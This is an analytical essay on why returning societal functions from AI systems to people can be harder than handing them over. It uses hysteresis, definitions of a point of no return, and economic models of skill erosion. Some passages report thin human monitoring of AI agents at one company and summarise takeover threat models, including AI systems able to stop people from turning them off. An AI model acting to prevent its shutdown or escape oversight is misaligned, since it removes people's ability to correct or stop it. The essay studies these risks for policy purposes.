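# Hysteresis and irreversibility in handing societal functions to AI systems

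## What is handed over to AI systems, and what would taking it back mean?

Governments, companies and professions use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for a growing share of the work that people used to do, such as assessing benefit claims, reading medical scans, answering customers and writing software. Each of these is a function, meaning a task that a society or an organisation needs done continually. A handover happens when an automated system takes over the routine performance of a function, whether or not people still sign off the results. A return happens when people, or an older arrangement, take the function up again and perform it to an acceptable standard without the system.

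Taking a function back from an AI system can be harder than handing it over. An office can install software in a few months, but ten years later the people who knew how to do the work may have retired, and the law may assume that the work is done at the software's speed. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that many small replacements of human work by AI could add up to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Anyone who shares that concern needs to know whether a society that notices this happening can still take functions back, and how long it has to do so.

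### Three degrees of handover

An office that pays housing benefit can hand its decisions over to an AI system to different degrees. At the lowest degree, a caseworker reads the file, asks the system for advice on what the claimant is owed, and decides the amount. At the next, the system produces the decision and the caseworker reviews it before it goes out. At the highest, the decision goes out without review, and a person sees the file only if the claimant complains.

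The degree of handover matters for taking a function back because it determines how much of the work people keep practising. A caseworker who takes advice from an AI system still does the whole job, one who reviews its decisions practises only the checking, and when the system decides unattended, nobody practises any of it. In practice, the line between review and no review is blurred. Someone who has forty seconds for each file and approves nearly all of them is a reviewer in name only, and the function is closer to unattended than it appears on the organisation chart.

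*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. It lists autonomy (how freely the system may choose its own steps) separately from monitoring (how often anyone checks). These two properties vary independently. A system can have wide freedom and be checked constantly, or follow narrow instructions and go unchecked until something goes wrong.

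The same list includes reversibility, by which Tomašev and colleagues mean whether anyone can undo the effects of a task. A firm can throw away a draft e-mail, for example, but cannot unsend one that has gone. Return is about taking back the function itself, and either can be possible without the other. A bank may be unable to undo a mistaken trade but able to stop using its trading system the same afternoon. A company whose system drafts all its letters can discard any one of them but may have nobody left who can write them.

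### Three kinds of return

Suppose the benefit office wants to stop using its system. It could buy a similar model from another supplier, go back to its older software, such as a program that applied fixed rules written by programmers, or give the files back to caseworkers.

These options solve different problems. Changing supplier helps if the present one goes bankrupt or triples its price. It does little if all current models share the same weakness, and nothing if a court rules that a human must decide. Strictly speaking, it is not a return, since the function stays with an AI system, though a buyer who calls a system "replaceable" may mean only this. Going back to older software removes the AI but keeps the work automated, and it is possible only if someone has kept the software running and its rules in line with the law. Going back to caseworkers requires that they have training, access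 to the files and the legal power to decide.

Whether a handover is reversible depends on what the function would go back to. The same office might change suppliers in a month, but need a year to revive the old program and several years to train enough caseworkers.

A function's fallback is the people, equipment and procedures that would perform it if the AI system went away. A benefit office that plans to process claims by hand, for example, needs staff, forms, telephone lines, a place to keep records and a rule for which claims come first. The reserve is the human part of the fallback, meaning what people can do unaided on the day the system stops.

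### Hysteresis, irreversibility and path dependence

Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history. Removing the cause of a change does not reverse the change, and reversing it takes a larger push than causing it did. A commuter choosing between bus and car illustrates the mechanism.

A commuter has no car and takes the bus. Driving would cost her $6 a day in fuel and parking, and buying a car would add $3 a day over the car's life, assuming for simplicity that it has no resale value. She will therefore buy one if the bus fare goes above $9. The fare rises to $10 and she buys a car. When the fare later falls to $7, she keeps driving, although she took the bus at that fare before. She has already paid for the car, so she now compares the fare with fuel and parking alone. She will return to the bus only if the fare drops below $6.

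The forward threshold is $9 and the backward threshold is $6. Between them, an observer needs to know the fare's history as well as its current level to tell how she gets to work. In a handover, the backward threshold corresponds to the threshold of return, which is how far the automated system's advantage must fall before its users go back to working without it. An office that adopted a system because it was slightly cheaper than caseworkers may keep it even after it becomes slightly more expensive.

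Hysteresis makes a change harder to reverse, but still possible. A change is irreversible if there is no feasible way to reverse it within stated limits on time and resources. For example, if enough commuters buy cars, the bus company closes the route, and then lowering the fare won't get anyone to work by bus next Monday. Given three years and a subsidy, the town might restart the service. Because the closure is irreversible within a week but may be reversible within three years, the definition has to include the limits.

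Path dependence means that earlier choices narrow later ones, because each step makes the alternatives less practical. Once she has a car, the commuter can take a cheaper house outside the town, and then a job on an industrial estate that no bus serves. Each decision makes the bus a worse option, even though she has not tried to switch back and no fare has crossed a threshold since she bought the car. Path dependence can lower the backward threshold and can end in irreversibility, but switching back may remain practical for a long time.

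### The extent of the handover in late 2026

Surveys measure how many organisations and people use AI, which is easier to count than how much they have handed over to it. The broadest American series is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a pool of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) states that 3.7% of businesses reported using AI to produce goods and services in September 2023, and about 10% did by late 2025. The Bureau then widened its question to cover AI "in any business function", and the share jumped to about 18%, so the older and newer figures are not directly comparable. By the start of December 2026, the share on the wider question had reached 25.0%, and 28.2% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months (Lichtenberg,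 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

AI use varies widely by industry and firm size. Lichtenberg reports that more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, while the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share in retail at around 14% in the spring. Willison found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in October. Because large firms are more likely to use AI, the share of workers at firms that use it is higher than the share of firms that do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

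Employees report more use of AI than these figures suggest, though much of it is infrequent. In August 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, according to Gallup's running survey, *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance.

A business counts as an AI user whether one clerk asks a chatbot to tidy an e-mail or a system rejects loan applications without human review. Working hours are a better guide to how much has been handed over. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for their jobs, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*. National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite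 Limited System Change* cites a survey by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos in which 27% of people who use AI at work said it had replaced tasks they used to do themselves. Frequent users tell Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in mental effort, as Kemp (2026) writes in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. Gallup also found that in organisations that have adopted AI, only 14% of employees strongly agreed in May that it had transformed how work gets done. Most of this use looks like advice, the lowest degree of handover, with people still doing the rest of the job.

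Businesses seem to have kept most of their staff so far. When the Census Bureau asked them between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change and 2.0% reported a decrease, according to figures given by Tabarrok. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 18% of businesses were using AI at the time. If every business that reported a decrease was using AI, then about one in nine of the businesses using it had cut staff because of it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, where 69% of firms used AI, and nine in ten executives still saw no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

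Staff can stay on and fall out of practice, so a steady headcount does not prove that they could take the work back. Announced layoffs also understate the loss of staff. Lichtenberg points out that the 208,000 American job cuts that companies had attributed to AI by October 2026 leave out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

AI companies have gone much further, especially in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of its merged code (code accepted into its working programs). The technology news site The Decoder reported an Anthropic figure of over 90% and added that human review of code had become the new bottleneck there. This is the middle degree of handover on a large scale, in which machines produce the work and people check it.

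Anthropic has also tried to measure the degree of handover, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement, through assisting, collaborating and leading, to full autonomy. "Leading" means that people give high-level instructions and supervise while the AI does most of the work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026. The share had been under 1% in February, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). More than 90% of the work was at the collaborating level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

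Anthropic got these numbers by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each type, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade. The 26% is best treated as rough because a Claude model was grading other Claude models' work. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26% itself, provided the grader applied the same standard in both months.

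People can formally remain in charge of AI systems while checking very little of what they do. In August an automated monitor at the company screened more than a billion decisions by Claude agents (copies of the model that carry out tasks over many steps) and blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors check finished work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer, 凤凰网 reported. People at the company read code closely enough to slow everything down, but they check almost none of the agents' individual steps.

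These shares don't show whether Anthropic could go back to writing code by hand. A laboratory where AI writes most of the code may still employ many engineers who learned to code by hand, while a firm with a much lower share may have let the last of its own go.

### What can block a return

If the benefit office has run on unattended decisions for ten years and now wants its caseworkers back, it may no longer have the expertise. The experienced staff have left or are out of practice, and newcomers never learned to assess a claim from beginning to end. Money alone cannot fix this loss of skill, called deskilling, quickly, because somebody has to teach and the learners need real cases.

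Even if the office has skilled staff, it may have dismantled the rest of its fallback by closing local branches, letting the licence for the old software lapse and no longer printing the forms. It can buy much of this again, but it first has to find out what it used to have, and the people who would remember may have left.

Redesigned institutions are a less visible obstacle to taking a function back. Once software can settle a claim in a day, a legislature may write a one-day deadline into law, add more exceptions than a person can remember, and cut the budget by the amount saved. Caseworkers as good as their predecessors would then fail, because they would have to meet harder requirements with less money.

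Finally, some people have an interest in keeping the system. The supplier wants to protect its contract, the officials who chose the software want to protect their reputations, and claimants like getting their money the next day. The claimants may have the strongest argument. An office can hire teachers and rent buildings on its own authority, but it needs the legislature to change the deadline, and the supplier and the claimants will both have a say there.

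## What could count as a point of no return?

A point of no return is the moment after which a society can no longer take a function back. Writers on AI and on climate change use the phrase in at least six senses, which differ in whether "can no longer" means impossible, too expensive, too slow or something else. The moment can fall years earlier or later depending on the sense used.

We can compare them all using one hypothetical case with invented numbers. A county has given its emergency dispatch desk to an AI system, which answers the calls, judges how urgent each one is and sends the ambulances. The forty dispatchers who used to do this have all left, and hiring and training replacements would take 18 months. The county can manage without dispatch for about an hour before people start to die who would otherwise have lived.

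### Physical impossibility and cost

On the strictest definition, the county passes the point of no return when going back becomes physically impossible. That will not happen to a dispatch desk, because the county can still hire people who can talk, listen and read maps. Human extinction would meet this standard, but very few handovers could, since people can usually relearn a skill even after everyone who had it has died. Under this definition, the desk would be recoverable even while the system was down and nobody was answering the phone.

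Cost limits what people can do long before physics does. The glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, makes a similar distinction for emissions cuts. *AR6 WGI Annex VII* (2021) separates cuts that are physically possible from those that are possible with available technology, and both from those whose benefits to society exceed their costs. By analogy, the county would pass the point of no return when going back costs more than it is worth.

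*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a definition of this kind for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It places a "reversibility threshold" at the point where rebuilding human expertise would cost so much for so long that institutions could not rationally choose it over the AI. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves and how much human capacity has been lost. A county could therefore cross it because its software improved, even if its dispatchers were as good as ever.

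Another problem with the cost definition is that the answer can change while the desk stays the same. Suppose going back would cost the county $6 million, and officials expect it to prevent $5 million worth of harm from the system's mistakes. By this definition, the desk is past the point of no return. If an inquiry then discovers that the system has been sending ambulances to the wrong addresses, and officials raise their estimate of the harm to $20 million, the desk becomes recoverable again, even though nobody has trained any dispatchers. The definition therefore describes a threshold at which returning is worth the cost, and the county can cross it in both directions.

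A stricter version counts only costs that nobody could pay. This avoids the problem, but most counties could pay $6 million, and a national government certainly could, so a single desk would almost never qualify.

### Time

Restaffing the dispatch desk takes 18 months, or about 13,000 hours, but the county can tolerate an interruption of only one hour. If the point of no return comes when restoring a function would take longer than the tolerable interruption, the county passed it as soon as it could no longer call its old dispatchers back within an hour.

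Climate scientists also define irreversibility relative to a timescale. In its glossary, the IPCC calls a changed state irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. The same glossary describes one kind of ice-sheet retreat as irreversible on a scale of decades to centuries, which leaves open whether the ice could return in ten thousand years.

The panel's previous report defined a state as irreversible if recovery takes significantly longer than the change itself took, a definition quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is ‘irreversible’* (2014). By that definition, the loss of the forty dispatchers would be reversible if they retired one by one over ten years, because recovery takes only 18 months, but irreversible if the county dismissed them all in one afternoon. How quickly they left makes no difference to someone waiting for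 an ambulance, so the newer definition suits societal functions better, with the tolerable interruption as the timescale of interest.

Both versions need one change to fit a societal function. The IPCC counts only recovery through natural processes, but people have to restaff an empty dispatch desk. For a societal function, the relevant period is how long people take to restore it when they are trying to.

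Even with that change, comparing restoration time with tolerable interruption only makes sense when the system has stopped or has become too dangerous to leave running. If it keeps answering calls while the county trains new staff, the 18 months delay the return to human staff but don't interrupt the service.

### Stable states

Some models of human skill have two stable states, one in which people keep the skill and one in which they have lost it, and the point of no return is the boundary between them. In the model from *The enrichment paradox* (2026), for example, human capability drops suddenly once AI passes a critical level of performance, and if people later stop using the AI, their recovery does not mirror the decline.

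Suppose the county hires five dispatchers to work alongside the system. The system takes nearly every call, the five get little practice, and within a year they have left. If the county instead hires forty and gives them all the calls, they stay in practice and can train their successors. The boundary is the number of dispatchers, somewhere between five and forty, above which the desk sustains itself. The empty desk is below that boundary, but a large enough effort would restore it, so this is a case of hysteresis rather than irreversibility.

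This definition is more useful before the desk is empty. For example, 25 of the 40 dispatchers might still be at work after the training college has closed and the county has stopped replacing people who leave. They could take over tonight if the system failed, so there is no problem under the time definition. But the desk would be empty in a few years unless somebody intervened.

*The enrichment paradox* compares this kind of dependence to *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside insects and has lost about 87% of its ancestral genome over some 200 million years. The comparison makes dependence on AI look more permanent than it has to be, because a county that has lost its last instructor can hire one from a neighboring county.

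### The last date for starting

Climate research defines the point of no return more practically, as the latest date at which action would still work. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) calculated how late governments could start cutting emissions and still keep global warming below a chosen limit in 2100.

Their calculation needs a temperature limit, a required probability of staying below it, and a policy, such as raising the share of renewable energy by two percentage points a year. For each possible starting year, a climate model with random variation gives the probability of meeting the limit. If that policy started in 2040, the chance of staying below 2°C would be 47%. The point of no return is the first starting year for which the probability is below the required level. If the required probability is 67%, the point of no return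 is 2035.

A faster policy, with the renewable share rising by five points a year, moves the date to 2045. If the world could stop all emissions overnight, which Aengenheyster and colleagues treat as the physical limit, the date would be 2051. It is 2022 if we require a 95% chance of success and allow only the slower policy, and 2062 if we accept even odds, assume an overnight stop and add large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air. All these dates are for the same 2°C limit. By comparison, small changes to the model's physical parameters moved the date by eight years at most, and usually by four or fewer.

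The county could make the same calculation. Suppose the supplier will withdraw its system at the end of 2029. If hiring and training take 18 months, the county must start by the end of June 2028. If it could recruit experienced dispatchers from its neighbours in nine months, it could wait until the end of March 2029. If hiring and training sometimes take two years and the county wants to be nearly certain of being ready in time, it must start by the end of 2027. All of these dates fall at least nine months before the withdrawal, while everything still appears to be working.

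The date of a sudden failure isn't known in advance, so the county can't work back from it to decide when to start preparing. While the desk is empty, no plan started today would protect the county against a failure tonight. The county can only shorten how long it is exposed.

### Influence

All of these definitions assume that somebody will be able to decide on a return. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, considered whether anyone would be, and put the point of no return at the day when people who want to reduce the risks of AI lose the ability to reduce them by much. That day may come years before any AI holds political power.

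Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a laboratory has built a superhuman AI but not released it, nobody knows how to make it safe, and competitors are about to release their own. In the second, weaker AI systems earn so much money throughout the economy that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or keep them out of powerful positions. In the third, AI tools for persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously. He added that influence might decline over several years rather than vanish in a day, and that the process may already have begun.

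Whether the county has passed this point depends on whose influence is at stake. Suppose the council signed a fifteen-year contract for the system against the wishes of the dispatchers' union. The union may have lost its last chance to change the outcome that day, even though all forty dispatchers were still working. The council could still pay to get out of the contract, and a state legislature could order it to.

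In *AI timelines and points of no return*, Gabriel Alfour distinguishes between hard and soft points of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn the systems off but will not want to, because economies, armed forces or romantic relationships have become too entangled with them. Alfour expects the soft point to come first and considers it about as difficult to recover from.

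In the discussion of the essay, one reader brought up GPT-4o, a model OpenAI discontinued when GPT-5 came out and then restored for paying customers because the public liked it. This shows that popularity can undo a withdrawal, but it is weak evidence of a point of no return, since OpenAI could have withdrawn the model again at any time. The county might be in a similar position if residents liked having their calls answered instantly and no council candidate wanted to campaign for a slower service.

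### Six answers about one desk

Whether the county has passed the point of no return depends on how that point is defined and on whether the AI system is still running.

| Definition | If the system fails tonight | If it runs until the county is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Physical impossibility | No | No |
| Cost | Only if going back costs more than it is worth | Only if going back costs more than it is worth |
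| Time | Yes, by about 13,000 hours | No |
| Stable states | Yes | Yes, until the county makes a large enough effort |
| Last date for starting | Yes | No, if the county starts early enough |
| Influence | Not while the council can order a return | Not while the council can order a return |

The disagreement would affect the county's spending. Officials who considered only whether a return to human dispatchers was physically possible or within the council's powers would see no reason to keep any dispatchers. If they considered how long the return would take, they would keep enough dispatchers on duty to take over within the hour.

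### Low influence and lost influence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is a failure-mode analysis, a study of the different ways in which something could go wrong. It uses separate quantities for people's current control over a function and their prospects for control in the future. People can have very little control today but a good chance of getting it back, and their prospects can be poor even when they have plenty of control now.

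H describes how much effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. Q is the probability that people avoid permanently losing meaningful influence, given some hazardous process such as a gradual transfer of decisions to AI. In symbols, Q = P(not E | F), where F is the process and E is the permanent loss.

Sienicki and Sienicki apply these quantities to humanity as a whole, but they can also be applied to a single dispatch desk. A county that has just dismissed its dispatchers has an H near 0, but its Q could still be high if the training college is open and the council can cancel the contract. A neighbouring county where people answer half the calls has a higher H, but its Q may be lower than the first county's if its instructors have retired and its contract forbids it to take over the other half.

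Even a very low Q does not show that the loss is permanent, because Q is only an estimate of what will probably happen. A long wait does not show it either. If people had not regained control by 2040, Sienicki and Sienicki would report only that, and they would call the loss irreversible only if they could explain why every realistic route back had closed. They also argue that a legal right to withdraw from an arrangement proves little. An organisation can have full authority over a system and physical access to it, yet be unable to switch it off because it has no workable alternative.

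The paper assigns no values to H or Q and describes the scale for H as uncalibrated. The distinction is still useful for judging other people's claims. A survey showing that AI makes most decisions in some field is evidence about H, but anyone who concludes from it that the field has passed a point of no return needs separate evidence about Q.

### Objections to the whole idea

Alfour's essay also describes its soft point of no return as a lack of geopolitical will to turn the systems off. A reader objected that political will comes and goes, so it is hard to see how a point that depends on it could be final. Alfour replied that he meant a state in which AI interests have captured so much that no independent will to govern is left, rather than a moment when nobody happens to want regulation.

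The reply improves the definition by shifting attention from what people want to whether any institution could still act on a change of mind. But it also makes the soft point very hard to confirm, since a single exception would disprove it. As possible exceptions, the reader suggested that a Chinese leader might decide superintelligence had to be stopped and demand international negotiations, or that voters in a democracy might elect opponents of AI after it had wrecked the labour market. The reader did not claim that these efforts would succeed, but nobody can rule that out in advance.

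Another objection is that limits of time and cost are value judgements. Someone has to decide that an hour without dispatch is tolerable and two hours are not, and a remote county where ambulances take ninety minutes anyway might decide differently. This is true, but the climate calculation is useful even though its 2°C limit and required probability of 67% are also value judgements. Once these values are stated, the date follows from them, and critics can try other values to see how it changes. Aengenheyster and colleagues found that accepting a one-in-three risk of failure instead of one in ten delays the date by seven to nine years, and that accepting 2°C of warming instead of 1.5°C delays it by about sixteen.

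A more cynical objection is that people often call a change irreversible when they do not want to reverse it. Much talk of irreversibility deserves this suspicion, including any version of the cost definition that counts a return as infeasible because the AI is better value for money. If a county could restaff its desk for $6 million but prefers to spend the money on schools, it has made a choice that may be good and that it can still reverse.

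A definition can meet all three objections by setting limits on quality, time and cost. A handover is then past the point of no return when no plan that people could start now would restore the function within those limits. The county might ask whether, within two years and for less than $10 million, dispatchers could be answering nine in ten calls within ten seconds. They could, so the handover is not past that point for a planned return, but it is if the time limit is one hour.

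Time is measured from the decision to return, so a change in political mood does not affect the result. The value judgements are explicit, so people can debate them. Because the question is what would happen if the county tried to return, a county that is merely unwilling does not count as unable.

The drawback of this precision is that it gives no single date for a whole society, because the question has to be answered separately for each function and each set of limits. "Past the point of no return" also no longer means "forever". The bus route, for example, could not reopen within a week but might within three years.

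A definition that counts time from the decision to return leaves out whether anyone will be able to make that decision. This is its largest omission, and the one that worried Kokotajlo. A county could remain 18 months away from a working dispatch desk for thirty years because its contract, budget and voters kept it from starting the work. Someone who wants to know whether people will take a function back has to examine those political obstacles separately.

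Stated limits are also easy to abuse. An official who wants a reassuring answer can allow five years for the return to human dispatch, or accept a standard of service that the old dispatchers would have found unacceptable. The best protection is to set the limits before the handover, while people who know what an hour without dispatch is like still work there.

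## Why can going back be harder than handing over?

The commuter who bought a car when the bus fare rose above $9 would go back to the bus only if the fare fell below $6, because she can't recover the money she spent on the car (a sunk cost). Uncertainty about the future widens this kind of gap, and a loss of skill can widen it further.

### Sunk costs and the value of waiting

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, calculated how much uncertainty adds to the difficulty of going back. In Dixit's model, a firm pays once to enter a market, then sells at a price that fluctuates randomly. It can close at any time but must pay the entry cost again to reopen. In the paper's central example, each unit costs $1 a year to produce, entry costs $4, closing is free, the interest rate is 2.5%, and the price typically moves by about 10% a year.

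If the price never changed, the firm should enter at any price above $1.10, which covers the running cost and the interest on the $4, and close at any price below $1. Because the price does change, the firm should wait to enter until the price reaches $1.47 and, once open, tolerate losses until the price falls to $0.77. The range of prices in which the firm stays as it is, open or closed, grows from 10 cents to 70. Dixit found that this gap is significant even when sunk costs are small.

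The firm waits to avoid a mistake it could not undo. Suppose a benefit office can buy an AI system for $4 million, and the system is equally likely to save $10 million over its life or nothing at all. Buying now gives an expected profit of $1 million. If the office instead waits a year, it can see how the system has worked elsewhere and buy only if the results are good. In that case it makes $5 million, if the delay loses it $1 million of savings. If the results are bad, it keeps its money. Waiting therefore gives an expected profit of $2.5 million. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value".

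Option value also keeps a loss-making firm open. If the firm closes and the price then recovers, it has to pay the $4 again, so it may do better to accept a small loss for a while. Real firms seem to behave this way. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observed that firms invest only when prices are well above average cost, and often operate at a loss for long periods.

With AI, leaving often costs more than adopting, because a subscription is cheap to start and a team of caseworkers is expensive to rebuild. If Dixit's firm paid the $4 when it left rather than when it entered, then under the same equations it would enter at about $1.34 and leave at about $0.68, so it would adopt sooner and stay longer. A firm that looked ahead would still hesitate before adopting, because it would count the cost of leaving from the start. An office that forgot this cost would adopt as soon as the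 system was worth more than $1, and would discover the cost only when it wanted to leave.

The gap does not always appear. In *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, Weeds (1999) studied firms that invest in research with unpredictable results. They too wait before starting, but they may drop a project while it still has positive expected profits. An organization might likewise end an AI pilot early if the pilot's value is mostly the chance of a future breakthrough.

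### Adopting before the harms are known

Option value matters most when a mistake could harm people outside the firm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which every sector can switch to a faster-improving technology that may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, each sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. As time passes without bad news, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe.

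The best policy in this model is to start with the sectors where the technology could do the least harm and expand slowly, speeding up only once a disaster looks unlikely. This caution would be unnecessary if every sector could switch back, because they could all adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive and drop it if harm appeared. When potential damages are large, faster technical progress can justify slower adoption, because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie in the distant future. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too fast.

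This result depends on society being able to learn about the harms without using the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms through real use. Faster adoption is then generally better because problems come to light sooner, and the argument is stronger if adoption is reversible. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning and recommends that the regulator cap how far a technology can expand in each period, adjusting the cap as evidence comes in.

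So the right speed depends partly on how likely a sector is to get stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman take that likelihood as given. Three models from 2026 offer explanations for it, all based on the fact that people lose skills they do not practise.

### When the cost of leaving is a lost skill

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a large group of workers who all do the same task, either alone or with AI. A worker who works alone earns s, her skill level, which runs from 0 to 1 for a full expert. If she works with AI, she earns b, the benefit of AI, whatever her skill.

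Skill changes with use:

- When she works alone, ds/dt = λ_H(1 − s), so practice closes a constant fraction of the gap to full skill per unit of time.
- When she uses AI, ds/dt = −λ_A s, so she loses a constant fraction of whatever skill she has left.

Here λ_H is the speed of relearning and λ_A is the speed of forgetting. Lambiotte's central case sets both to 0.2, and one unit of time is the average interval between the moments when a worker reconsiders how she works. If that interval is a week, someone with no skill reaches 18% of full skill after one week of practice and 63% after five. These speeds are illustrative, and very few professions can be learned that quickly.

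When a worker reconsiders, she looks at a randomly chosen colleague, who may work the other way. She copies that colleague with probability 1/2 + 0.4 × (the colleague's earnings − her own). If the colleague earns 0.5 more, she copies him 70% of the time. But the colleague's earnings may differ from what she would earn after switching. For example, an AI user who copies a successful expert adopts the expert's way of working but doesn't gain the expert's skill.

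#### Two thresholds

Suppose everyone is an expert and one worker tries AI. She earns b while the others earn 1, so her habit spreads only if b is greater than 1. The speeds of forgetting and relearning don't affect this threshold, because nobody has lost any skill yet.

Suppose that everyone uses AI and has lost all their skills, and one worker goes back to working alone. Her skill starts at zero and grows for as long as she keeps going, but she sees colleagues earning b with no effort and may give up. Her way of working spreads if, on average, she wins over more than one colleague before giving up. Lambiotte shows that it spreads only if her skill, averaged over the time she holds out, is greater than b. Near the threshold, she lasts two weeks on average, and her average skill over that time is 0.32.

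The workers therefore adopt AI when it is worth more than expert work, but return to working without it only when it is worth less than a third of expert work. Between those values, a population stays as it is, whether expert or dependent on AI. Without skill loss, workers would switch in both directions at the same point, where AI is worth as much as expert work. Lambiotte added 20 people working alone to simulations with 10,000 AI users, and their chance of bringing the others back fell to zero as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

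If people relearn twice as fast, the return threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49, because someone who tries working alone gets further before she gives up. How fast people forget doesn't affect the threshold, because a fully dependent population has no skill left to lose.

Forgetting matters earlier, while some people still work alone. At b = 0.6 a population can go either way, and in the central case it tips towards dependence when 59% of people use AI. It tips at 48% if people forget twice as fast and at 71% if they forget half as fast. These figures assume that skills have had time to adjust to the way people work. Training for people who want to return should therefore raise the return threshold, while AI tools that keep their users practising should make it harder to tip the population towards dependence.

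#### A temporary advantage

Lambiotte also asked whether a short period of cheap or unusually good AI could have a lasting effect. To test this, he made 2% of decisions to reconsider random, to represent a little experimentation. This makes each state easier to leave and moves the thresholds closer together, to 0.82 for adoption and 0.48 for return.

A mostly expert population started with a benefit of b = 0.6. The benefit then doubled to 1.2, as it might during a price war between AI companies, and later returned to 0.6. When the higher benefit lasted 15 time units, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed dependent on AI. At 16 units 30% did, and at 17 units all of them did. If people reconsider once a week, 17 units is about four months.

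The required period ranges from about 11 time units when forgetting is fast to 37 when it is slow. In the central case, it rises to about 24 when people experiment less. A population "stayed dependent" if more than half of it was still using AI 400 time units later, which is between seven and eight years if each unit is a week. Over a long enough time, the dependence would end by chance.

The gap between switching to AI and switching back also depends on how fast b changes. If b rises from 0.1 to 1.2 over about two years and later falls at the same rate, most people switch to AI when b reaches 1.11 and switch back only when it falls to 0.19. When b changes much more slowly, they switch at 0.86 and 0.45. A fast-moving technology can therefore produce a wider gap than the thresholds alone suggest, because people take time to change their habits.

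#### Who has the skill

What happens next depends on how skill is divided between AI users and people working alone, as well as on how many people use AI and how skilled they are on average. Suppose 70 of 100 workers use AI at b = 0.6, and 60 of the 100 are fully skilled while the rest have no skill. If all 30 people working alone are skilled, and 30 of the AI users are too, the boundary Lambiotte found in simulations puts the group on course to return to unaided work. If only 6 of those working alone are skilled, and 54 of the AI users are, everyone ends up using AI.

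The difference arises because colleagues can judge the skill of someone who works without AI from what she earns, while an AI user's skill is hidden and fading. When 70% of workers use AI, a unit of skill contributes about three times as much to a return if the person who has it works without AI. In this setting, average skill predicted the outcome of 86% of runs. Using the average skill of each group and the spread of skill among those working without AI raised this to 97%.

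#### Unable or unwilling

In this model, workers who depend on AI could regain the skill to work without it, but they don't do so on their own. Each compares what she earns today with and without AI, and most give up before the effort pays off. Suppose the population is at b = 0.6 and an employer bans AI. On the weekly clock, every worker's skill passes 0.6 in about five weeks, and from then on she does better alone than with AI. If the employer lifted the ban a few weeks later, workers would have little reason to return to AI.

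The model therefore gives more reason for hope than its return threshold suggests, at least where somebody can coordinate the return. But how long the work stays worse depends on the skill. In a profession that takes five years to learn, the employer would have to accept several years of worse work, and Dixit's firm might reasonably decline to pay for them.

The model also leaves out employers. Its workers decide for themselves and copy each other, which fairly describes students or freelance programmers. In a benefit office, management decides whether caseworkers use the system, so Dixit's account of one organisation weighing its sunk costs fits better. Skill loss still matters there, because it determines how much it will cost to stop using the system.

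Lambiotte also assumes that AI produces equally good work for everyone. When he let the user's own skill improve the result, the gap between the thresholds shrank. In a version of the model with experimentation and a penalty for widespread use, the gap was 0.24 when skill added nothing, 0.14 when skill counted for a fifth as much as in unaided work, and 0.05 when it counted for two fifths as much. Going back should therefore be easier where AI works best for expert users.

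### When AI work loses value as it spreads

A month before Lambiotte's paper, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) published a closely related model in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*. It gives more weight to crowding, the loss of value when many people produce similar work with similar tools. An advertising agency's slogans may stand out if it alone uses AI, but slogans start to sound alike if every agency does. In the model, the payoff from AI work is a basic benefit minus a penalty that grows with the share of people using AI.

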